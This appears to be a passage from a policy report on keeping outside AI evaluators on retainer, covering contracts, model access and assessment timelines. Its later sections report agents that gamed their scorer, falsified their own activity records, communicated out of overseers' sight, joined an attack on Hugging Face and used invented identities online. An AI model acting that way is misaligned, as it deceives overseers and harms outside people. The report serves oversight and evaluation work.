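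Inspections gave the government plenty of warning, but the warnings didn't always reach the people making decisions. Robert Kadlec, the senior health official responsible for emergency preparedness, told the subcommittee that nobody had informed him of the April 2020 findings before the award. Emergent also hid evidence. According to an outside consultant's email, in February 2021 its employees removed warning tags from two containers of vaccine about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, and put tags back that evening.

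An evaluator has no factory to keep clean and needs far less money than Emergent did. Emergent's fee was about $325 million a year, roughly a thousand times the $300,000 that might keep five evaluators ready. But mistakes are easier to catch in vaccines. Johnson & Johnson could test a batch and throw it away, while a government may act on a faulty assessment of an AI model without ever finding the fault. A government therefore has even more reason to check an evaluator before an emergency than it had to check Emergent.

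### Cyber incident-response retainers

Many companies keep a specialist firm on retainer to investigate any break-in to their computer systems. This is the closest commercial parallel to a retained evaluator, because the client is buying scarce technical judgement at short notice. A typical contract might promise a call with an investigator within a few hours and someone on site within a day or two. Clients often pay in advance for a block of hours, and some firms let them spend unused hours on training or security tests. Cheaper retainers fix only the terms and the hourly rate.

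Britain's National Cyber Security Centre accredits firms that respond to cyber attacks. Those at its Enhanced Level can handle attacks on government departments and critical infrastructure, while those at its Standard Level serve most other organisations. Accreditation shows that a firm is competent, but whether it must have staff available when a client needs them depends on the contract.

A firm can afford to promise fast help to many clients because they rarely all need it together. Suppose it has 100 retained clients, and each needs a team for three weeks once every five years. The average number of teams at work is

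100 clients × 1/5 call-out a year × 3/52 of a year ≈ 1.2 teams.

A firm with five teams and 100 clients would have at least one team free about 99% of the time if attacks on the clients were independent. But hackers can use a single flaw in common software against thousands of organisations. If such a flaw exposed 20 of the firm's clients in one week, its teams could start work for only a quarter of them.

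In March 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software at tens of thousands of organisations within days, too many for any industry to send investigators to them all. Microsoft published fixes and then a simple tool that organisations without security staff could run themselves. It is hard to establish how well retainers with security firms worked that month, because companies seldom publish what happened when they called for help.

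The European Union has set up a public version of these retainers. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, the EU pays private firms to be part of a Cybersecurity Reserve that member states can call on after a serious attack. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received €36 million to run it for three years. If the reserved services aren't needed for an emergency, the firms use them to help prepare for future attacks. The reserve is too new to judge by its results. The rule on unused services would suit AI retainers well, though, because evaluators can spend unused time updating their tests.

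Evaluators might cope with a surge better than cyber investigators do. Every hacked company needs its own investigation, but one sound assessment of a new model could serve every government that trusts the evaluator. The governments would have to agree in advance to share at least summaries of the findings. Cyber firms have an easier job in other ways, because they practise on real break-ins all year and their client controls the network they need to examine.

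### Nuclear support organisations

Nuclear regulators routinely use outside experts from technical support organisations. Germany's main one is GRS, a non-profit company with several hundred employees. The federal government and Germany's technical inspection associations each own 46% of it, and two states own the rest. Public bodies commission GRS to study reactor accidents, review safety questions and develop simulation software. This paid work keeps up the skills its staff would need in an emergency.

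When reactors at Fukushima failed in March 2011, GRS opened its emergency centre and spent the following weeks analysing information from Japan for the German government. The government didn't have to find or negotiate with experts because GRS already worked for it.

Germany had experts ready, but ministers didn't wait for them. Within days of the accident, the government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. The Reactor Safety Commission, with help from GRS, reviewed the safety of the country's plants and reported only in mid-May. The review informed the longer debate over nuclear power but came too late for the first and most urgent decision. Retained AI evaluators would face the same difficulty unless they could give ministers a rough answer in the first few days.

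Steady work also costs much more than a retainer. France's counterpart to GRS, the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), had about 1,700 staff and an annual budget somewhat under €300 million. In January 2025 France merged it with the nuclear regulator. The government argued that a single body would work more efficiently. Critics, including many IRSN staff, feared that experts would lose their independence from the officials who make decisions.

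Nuclear experts have advantages that AI evaluators lack. Reactors change slowly, so someone who has studied one design can use that knowledge for decades, while a test of an AI model may be obsolete within months. The law also requires reactor operators to give their regulators information. A nuclear regulator always has safety reviews to give its experts, but the United States doesn't license AI models, so an American agency would have to create regular work for its evaluators.

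### The conditions for readiness

The difference between GRS and Emergent suggests that regular paid work matters more than the size of the fee. GRS's staff did related work every week, while Emergent received a large fee for a plant that had never run at full capacity. A government could ask its retained evaluators to test each major model when it becomes public. This would keep their tests current and give officials a record of normal progress to help them recognise a jump. The standby fee alone wouldn't cover this testing, because four exercises a year, each taking five people three days, would use 60 of the 100 person-days that a $300,000 fee buys and leave 40 for maintaining tests.

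Exercises should test the promise the government is paying for. One unannounced order for 150,000 tarps would have shown FEMA that its 96-hour deadline would not be met. An exercise for evaluators should likewise begin with a real, unannounced task order and involve everyone named in the contract. The government could supply a model it has trained to hide a particular skill, without telling the evaluators which one. Officials could then check the evaluators' report against the right answer, which they won't have in a real emergency.

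Someone also has to inspect the evaluator, and failed inspections have to affect its pay. Inspectors repeatedly found faults at Emergent, but the company kept collecting its fee until the contamination came to light. An agency could check twice a year that the evaluator's named staff still work there, that their security clearances are valid and that the tests run on current models. It should check these things directly, because Emergent's removal of the tags shows the danger of relying on what a supplier chooses to show. The retainer should define failure precisely enough that the agency can stop paying without going to court. The official who approves the fee should receive every inspection report.

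Several suppliers are safer than one if they aren't likely to fail for the same reason. FEMA had more than one supplier of special meals, and they ran out of capacity at the same time. When one plant made two vaccines, one contaminated the other, putting both at risk. An agency choosing evaluators should ask how many other clients have first claim on their staff, and prefer organisations with different staff and tests. A second team on the same terms would double the standby fee to $600,000 a year. An agency that can't afford this could pay one team to be ready and keep a second on a zero-hour retainer.

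The agency has to be ready too, as FEMA's record shows. At least two officials should have the authority to place an order, so that one person's holiday doesn't delay the response, and both should take part in the exercises. The agency should also begin replacing each retainer well before it expires. In 2016, FEMA adopted a planning tool that emails staff when they need to start on the next contract. A shared calendar would be enough for a handful of retainers.

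## How retained evaluators would get access to the models

Even a well-rehearsed team needs access to a model to test it, and a retainer can't provide that access. Only the government and the evaluator sign the retainer, so it places no duty on the company that built the model. If the company refuses access or takes three weeks to agree, the government has paid for experts who can do little more than an ordinary customer.

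Unreliable access also raises the price of each day that a retainer saves:

price per day = extra cost ÷ (days saved × chance that the developer gives access promptly)

For the illustrative retainer with a $300,000 standby fee, a day costs about $24,000 if developers always give access promptly, and about $119,000 if they do so in only one in five emergencies. Getting developers' consent in advance takes mainly lawyers' time, so it may add more value than a larger standby fee would.

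Evaluators can test a released model through the developer's public interface without special permission. But the safeguards stay on, and a refusal shows little about what the model could do without them. UK AISI learned how well the Astra models attack networks because it had versions with the cyber safeguards switched off. A developer may also mistake the tests for a real attack and close the account. Public accounts also don't give access to unreleased models.

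### Three agreements

Three agreements need to be in place before an emergency. The government needs a testing agreement with the developer, in which the developer promises access to its models, and a retainer with the evaluator. The developer and the evaluator need a standing access agreement that lets named evaluators test the developer's models on agreed terms.

| Point to settle | Testing agreement (government and developer) | Retainer (government and evaluator) | Standing access agreement (developer and evaluator) |
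|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Which models, including unreleased ones, and how soon after a call | Which kinds of model the team must be able to test | Accounts for each version |
| Reduced safeguards | A version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests | Clearances and secure premises | Who may use that version, and where |
| Computing budget | Who pays, and how many runs can go at once | How the evaluator recovers its costs | Limits on the evaluator's account |
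| Logs | The government's own copy of the records | How long the evaluator keeps its copy | Which records may leave the company |
| Secrecy | Consent to share confidential information with outsiders | Handling of classified information | Permission to report to the government |
| Liability | Limits on using the findings for other purposes | Who pays for damage that a test causes | A promise not to sue over agreed testing |
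| Publication | What the government may release | When the findings come out | Corrections and redactions, but no veto |

Most problems would come from agreements that contradict each other. Suppose a retainer requires the evaluator to report to officials within three days, but the evaluator has promised the developer not to share findings without its approval. If the developer refused, the evaluator would have to break one of the contracts. A government can prevent this by using the same secrecy and publication terms in all three agreements.

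The testing agreement should also name the government's retained evaluators, or at least the kind of organisation that qualifies. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, so officials need a clear basis for passing it to a contractor. The developer's written consent would help provide that basis.

Developers limit how much work one account can do at once, and these limits are likely to be a bigger problem than computing costs. At the median price of $168 per run, a dozen runs of the Zero Energy test cost about $2,000. If each run takes 15 hours, all twelve can finish in 15 hours when run together, but they take 90 hours if the account allows only two at a time. A testing agreement should therefore guarantee a minimum number of simultaneous runs.

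Liability needs attention because the tests themselves can do harm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's 2026 disclosure that its models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during cyber tests. The test environments had been misconfigured and left connected to the internet. A retained team working in a hurry, with a model stripped of its safeguards, could make the same mistake.

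A government that wanted three evaluators to be able to test five developers' models would need 23 contracts: five testing agreements, three retainers and 15 standing access agreements. The parties could not negotiate that many in a week, but lawyers could write one standard text for each type and adapt it. Charnock and colleagues recommend such templates to save both sides time.

### What the US government has arranged

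The US government has announced testing agreements with five developers, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

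The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from several agencies work on AI and national security and give regular feedback on the evaluations.

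The partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic have a weak legal basis. They rest on memoranda of understanding, according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions, and a court is unlikely to enforce them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress has also not written the centre's job of managing these agreements into law.

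NIST mentions only "evaluators from across government" as possible participants in the tests. A METR employee under contract to the Commerce Department might not count as one.

President Trump added a second route in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers who choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they select together with the government. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or permit.

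An evaluator might qualify as a trusted partner, since the order's stated purpose for early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. But trusted partners get the model after the government's own period of access, so an evaluator admitted this way could get it a month late. The order also sets its threshold by hacking ability alone, so it wouldn't cover a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking.

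The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise would catch an error. Liu proposes federally funded research centres as assessors.

In August, the White House finished the voluntary framework the order required, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It chose not to publish the text, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models (those the developer doesn't release for download) with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national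 security risks". It doesn't clearly define either term. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

This arrangement suits a routine pre-launch check better than an emergency. A capability jump may appear in a model that a company uses internally for months, or after release, when someone finds a better way to use it. The 30 days of access would cover neither case.

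Nothing the government has disclosed about the CAISI agreements, the order or the framework shows that it has the right to bring in outside evaluators. An unpublished clause might give it that right, but evaluators can't prepare for access they don't know about. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that even the list of trusted partners is secret.

An agency could get round the gap in two ways. It could hire an outside expert as a temporary official, who would evaluate the model from within government, but this would involve the slow hiring and strict conflict-of-interest rules that make contracts attractive. Or an outside evaluator could supply a test for government staff to run. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, shows how this might work. Scale wrote the 600 questions in partnership with the centre and kept them private, according to FedScoop. CAISI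 could put those questions to an unreleased model without any Scale employee seeing the model.

CAISI has also begun research on running rigorous evaluations while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. In March 2026 it signed an agreement for this work with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data held by someone else, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). This approach could work well for a fixed list of questions. It would help less with elicitation, which is hard to do without seeing the model's responses.

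### What has changed since October 2026

Since October, AI companies have gone further than the government in admitting outsiders. Six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the companies met government officials to discuss next steps. They have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee overseeing their control teams should meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

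These auditors will work for the companies, and no published term lets the government send its own auditors or call on the companies' auditors in an emergency. The accord also covers a different group of companies from CAISI's announced testing agreements. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but didn't sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but haven't announced testing agreements.

On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act against their instructions or escape their controls. The practices advise developers to have independent evaluators check their controls, monitoring and detection, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also advise developers to share information about incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the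 NSA. The practices are voluntary and let developers choose the evaluators.

The biggest step came on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, the four can get intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

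OpenAI's agreements with METR and Apollo already provide much of what a government would need from a standing access agreement. If a government retained either organisation, the evaluators would already know OpenAI's systems and have permission to work with them. But the agreements cover assessments that OpenAI chooses, so the evaluators would still need its consent to investigate a question from the government.

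### Degrees of access

Outside evaluators can have anything from a customer's view of a model to something close to an employee's.

| Degree of access | What the evaluator gets | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model with its safeguards on | What any customer can do now |
| Special interface | Unreleased versions or reduced safeguards, and higher usage limits | What the model can do at its best |
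| Access to the model's workings | Its internal signals, the ability to retrain it, sometimes the complete model | How easily someone could remove its safeguards, and whether it is hiding an ability |
| Embedded assessment | Internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site | How the developer uses and controls its models |

Most outside evaluations have used an interface. Charnock and colleagues, mainly researchers at the research organisation GovAI, acknowledge that this is usually enough for testing a finished model before release. It would probably also be enough to answer a minister's first question after a jump, which is how capable the model is. A special interface with safeguards off and generous limits can be ready within hours if the accounts already exist.

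Evaluators can't learn through an interface what the company's own AI agents have been doing with the new ability, or whether the company's monitoring would detect it. METR, for example, needed to work inside Anthropic to find a monitoring flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with the company's infrastructure. If officials suspect that a model has already misused its new ability, they need evaluators working inside the company.

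Embedded assessment also has a security advantage. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and stolen credentials are among the most common ways attackers get into organisations. The danger is greatest when the credentials give access to the model's inner workings, because a thief might copy the model or remove its controls. A company can instead have evaluators use its laptops in a locked room and log what they do.

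Evaluators working in a developer's offices will overhear conversations and see projects unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators physically away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. With strict enough rules, they add, an evaluator might pose less of a risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

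One proposal is continuous assessment, with evaluators permanently inside the company, much as the American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. In an emergency the evaluators would already know the systems, and the legal paperwork would be done. No other proposal for access comes as close to real readiness, but this one occupies skilled people all year. A government that can't spare them could instead ask every developer for a special interface, and have its retained team vetted and registered for on-site work in case the interface isn't enough.

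### The terms to agree in advance

Charnock and colleagues propose four groups of terms for embedded assessments. They wrote the terms for an agreement between a developer and an evaluator, so a government would need to adapt them to an emergency.

Evaluators should see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. They should be able to request more access during the work, and the developer should grant it unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. In an emergency, the developer should have to answer by a deadline, such as 24 hours, so that officials can act on a refusal instead of losing time waiting for a reply.

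**Security and information handling.** The developer can restrict evaluators to its own devices, log their activity and stop them from taking copies away, which may make it willing to show them more. But these restrictions could also keep the government from getting the records of the runs, even if its retainer entitles it to them. The testing agreement should let the developer send the records directly to the government over a secure channel.

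**Independence.** Evaluators should control the conclusions of their reports, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues don't recommend excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, because so few people have the skills. These terms can't remove every pressure, since a company that grants access can decline to renew it.

The developer should promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed limits. The terms should also cover what happens if a court orders evaluators to hand over their notes. Developers have reason to worry about such orders, since a federal court made Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of the bank's systems. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state calls a loss of control of the company's models, and OpenAI might hesitate to let outsiders create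 new records that the state could demand.

Publication is harder to settle. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the developer allowed to remove sensitive information but not findings it simply dislikes. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication. This clause might persuade more companies to take part, but if a developer used it, the public would learn only that an assessment had happened. A government should rule out the clause for emergency work, in line with its retainer.

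Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows what terms a developer has accepted. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are close to the proposal, but the rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

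The two kinds of agreement differ most in whom evaluators tell first about problems. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report concerns to a senior safety employee, then to the company's board, and to a government body only if both have failed to deal with a serious one. They expect even this last step to be difficult to establish while assessments are voluntary. Under a retainer, evaluators would report to the government from the start. Some companies that welcome evaluators who report to the board may refuse to host the same people if they report to the government.

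A workable compromise might be for evaluators to report to the company in normal times and to the government once an agreed event has occurred. The October practices could supply part of the definition of that event. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they describe a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's controls, and a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. But a capability jump can also occur when models are following instructions, as when the Astra models attacked Zero Energy because UK AISI told them to. The agreement would therefore also need the retainer's own trigger, an ability that officials had forecast models would not have.

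Only the developer can see many of these events. Unless it also promises to report them promptly, the evaluators may not learn of a jump until the public does.

### When the developer doesn't cooperate

The US government has no general power to make a company open its models to evaluators, but it can put blunt pressure on one that refuses. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen security before they returned, as Forlini (2026) describes in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. After that, a company that wants to sell its model has good reason to cooperate, but the threat of export controls would mean much less to a company using a powerful model only internally.

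A law could require access, but President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin sees signs that narrower measures, such as mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress, might win that many votes. Officials would learn from these reports when to call their evaluators, but a reporting requirement wouldn't give the evaluators access to the models.

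Illinois already requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, though the audit covers compliance with the developer's published safety framework and related duties. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses access for an Article 92 evaluation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to using qualified independent evaluators.

The Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, and federal judges backed the decision the following month, according to CIO Dive. Anthropic's partnership with CAISI still continued. Technical testing can apparently continue during a serious dispute with the government if a different agency runs it.

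That separation may be getting weaker. Officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Responsibility was already blurred. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, its point of contact was the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. A company in a dispute with the government might reasonably fear that whatever it showed testers would reach the officials it was fighting.

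Outside evaluators could be particularly useful because the company may trust them more than it trusts the government. In the testing agreement, the government could promise to use the findings to deal with the danger and not in an unrelated lawsuit or purchasing decision. The promise would have to be narrow, since even a government in court with the developer could not agree to ignore evidence that a model was dangerous.

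Government control over publication is also a concern for the evaluators. Administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. If evaluators joined the centre's work, a fixed publication date in the retainer would help protect them from a similar order.

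CAISI's tasks include testing foreign models, but a foreign company has little reason to sign an agreement with it. If the model is closed, evaluators may have access only through the public interface, where the developer can record every question they ask. They would have to write new tests for each assessment or accept that a secret test can no longer be treated as secret once they have used it.

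For most governments, the leading American AI companies are foreign developers. UK AISI has tested their models with their consent, but Britain can't assume that the US government will always allow it. The August framework left it unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Export controls like those on Anthropic's models could also keep a new model from a British agency and the evaluators it retains when both needed it. Britain would do well to ask the US government for a standing exemption for safety testing, and to retain at least one American evaluator that could work on the model inside the United States.

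**An openly released model.** When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, evaluators don't need its permission to start. They can examine the model's workings and retrain it to remove its safeguards, as a criminal could. If the government has already signed the retainer, they can begin immediately. The August framework excludes open models, so officials may not have examined the model before its release, which makes a quick assessment afterward more important.

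Evaluators who download a model must run it themselves, and the largest open models need expensive specialised computers. A small non-profit may not own enough of them to run a dozen long tests at once, so the retainer should reserve computing power in advance, either from a commercial supplier or on the government's own machines. The evaluators could test what the model can do, but without the developer's usage records they could not tell how people were already using it. Since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, the assessment would mainly help officials decide which defences to strengthen first.

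## What an assessment made in days can establish

Evaluators with access to a model seldom get enough time to test it, even when there is no emergency. OpenAI agreed to give the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. A retained team called out after a capability jump would have about as long as SecureBio did, so officials should know beforehand what four or five days of testing can establish.

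### From the call to the first report

Suppose an official calls the retained team about a result that nobody forecast, such as UK AISI's on Zero Energy. Under the response times suggested earlier, the team's first written report is due three days after it gets access to the model.

The call should first address whether the surprising result is real. The official can immediately send the test settings and full run records, and the evaluator can check them for faults before the developer opens any accounts. If an AI agent is still doing harm, stopping it comes first. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations online. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

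By the end of the first day, the official and the evaluators should agree on a few questions. The best example to follow is an investigation at OpenAI that began the same month, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, settled seven questions with OpenAI on the day they started, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the dates the work would cover, but under a retainer the official would choose them. Each question should help the official make a decision. An official deciding whether hospitals must take old systems offline needs to know if the model can break in from outside, and can wait for its chemistry score.

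The developer then opens the accounts it promised in its testing agreement. The team should spend its first hour checking them, because an account with the wrong settings can waste a night of runs. It should also check its own tools. At OpenAI, the investigators used an AI model to analyse the agents' records, and safeguards against hacking interfered until OpenAI switched them off. METR calls that change crucial to the work.

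The team should first run the new model and its predecessor on the same tasks, with the same tools and time limit, because a score means little to a minister without another to compare it with. If the account allows enough simultaneous runs, the results can be ready the next day.

While the tests run, some of the team should read the records for faults and cheating. Another evaluator, or a second team if the government has one, should run a different test of the same ability. Someone who had no part in building the tests should then look for other explanations of the result. A misconfigured task, a leaked answer or an unusually generous time limit could each produce what looks like a jump in ability.

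The first report should fit on a page or two. In it, the team might tell ministers that once the model is inside a network like the simulated one, it takes over nearly every time, that they don't yet know whether it can get in, and that an answer should come within ten days. The report should also list the questions the team dropped for lack of time, since readers may otherwise take silence on biology to mean the evaluators found nothing there.

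### Which answers come in days

Evaluators can confirm that a model has an ability much faster than they can show that it lacks one. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated Zero Energy in 12 runs out of 12. If the runs were independent, the lowest success rate that would produce such a streak at least 5% of the time is

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%.

A dozen runs are enough to show that the model usually succeeds at this task. Twelve failures would prove far less, because a model that succeeds about one time in five would still fail all 12 runs about 7% of the time.

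A team that sees no instance of a behaviour in *n* independent runs can say with about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs, the team needs about 3,000 runs with no misbehaviour. At Zero Energy's medians of $168 and 15 hours a run, those runs would cost about $500,000 and take nearly 19 days with 100 going at once.

The times below are rough estimates, and they assume that the team has access and suitable tests from the start.

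| What officials want to know | Realistic time | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the surprising result hold up? | One to three days | Complete records and about a dozen repeat runs |
| Could earlier models do the same? | One to three days | Continued access to the earlier models |
| Do the public version's safeguards have a gap? | Days to find one, weeks to show that gaps are rare | Skilled red-teamers |
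| Does the gain extend to other fields? | A week or more | Existing tests and specialists in those fields |
| What is the most the model can do? | Weeks | Many changes of prompts, tools and time limits |
| What have the developer's own agents done with the ability? | About a month | Complete internal records |
| Why did the behaviour arise, and will the developer's fix work? | Weeks or months | Training records and access to the model's workings |

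A full investigation would have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and METR acknowledges that it could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. Narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner.

### Three real assessments

No government has yet published a call-out of this kind, but three assessments from 2026 come close.

| | METR at Anthropic, March | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | UK AISI on its own runs, July to August |
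|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | Three | The institute's own staff |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site in three visits, four weeks to publication | One hour to stop the runs, one week to publish |
| Access | Part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and talks with nine researchers, but not the main model | Records of all 122 runs |
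| Main finding | Several previously unknown weaknesses | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack | Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 runs |
| Main limit | One person and a narrow subject | AI agents did much of the analysis | A few events under unusual conditions |

According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own agents. The exercise was a planned pilot, so nobody was handling a crisis at the same time. Charnock and colleagues consider it the first embedded assessment of a leading AI company's internal systems. One person found real weaknesses in three weeks, but a retained team couldn't certify a company's whole monitoring system in five days. It could look for gaps and report any it found. The team would work faster if its members had worked at the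 company before, which is a reason to name people in the retainer and keep the same ones.

The Hugging Face investigation was closer to an emergency. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software through one specified flaw. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a shared part of its software system where they could leave messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had impossible tasks, and they cooperated to trick the program that scored them. METR concludes that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal answers. A search of the records found only a few agents that briefly considered warning a human, and none that tried to.

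This investigation also shows how little a three-day report can establish. The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July, left on the night of 31 July and sent OpenAI a draft a day later. They wrote in the draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete their data was and had received the full set of messages only late on the final day.

On their second visit, the investigators checked how well their data covered the agents involved. They had about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions, and they looked in them for the agents that wrote 100 randomly chosen messages. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled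 a wider set, in which a similar check traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent, six of them less precisely.

The investigators learned only on their third visit, with fuller data, that agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The investigators also discovered that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' plan was the name of the agent that organised much of it. A government that acted on the first draft would have known neither fact.

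OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so the investigators could read what it had done but couldn't run experiments to see how it would have behaved in other circumstances. They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each set. Their agreement didn't cover the company's safeguards, its planned fixes or any related incidents. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions in drafting the report.

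The transcripts were so long that the investigators handed most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been based on the same model. The analysis agents wrote well over 1,000 pages, and the humans could check only some of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading, which made malicious acts sound harmless. METR found no case of an analysis agent lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. It also says that three people could not have done the work in the available time without these agents.

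METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits on that help in six days. OpenAI supplied the credits free. By comparison, a call-out of five people for ten days costs $150,000 in the earlier cost example. A retainer that pays only for people's time would leave a team in this position unable to read most of its evidence, so the government should either budget for the analysis or have the developer promise computing credits in its testing agreement.

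UK AISI worked faster because it owned the systems and records. It had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one machine. Staff then searched all 122 runs with automated tools, read the important parts themselves, and found 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. Cyber Daily reports that it published its findings on 4 August. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that a 35-page technical report accompanied them.

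Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), taking 17 actions in all, and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 (3%), taking two. The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, but their true rate could still be as high as about 7%. These rates are also uncertain because the runs weren't independent, as later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

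The response was quick, but no one noticed the actions until three days after they began on 25 July, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had accepted the risk of internet access with older models and didn't review that decision quickly enough as models improved. UK AISI planned to have METR review the incident, but the two were still working out the scope when UK AISI published. A retainer could have settled most of the scope in advance.

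### How a quick test can mislead

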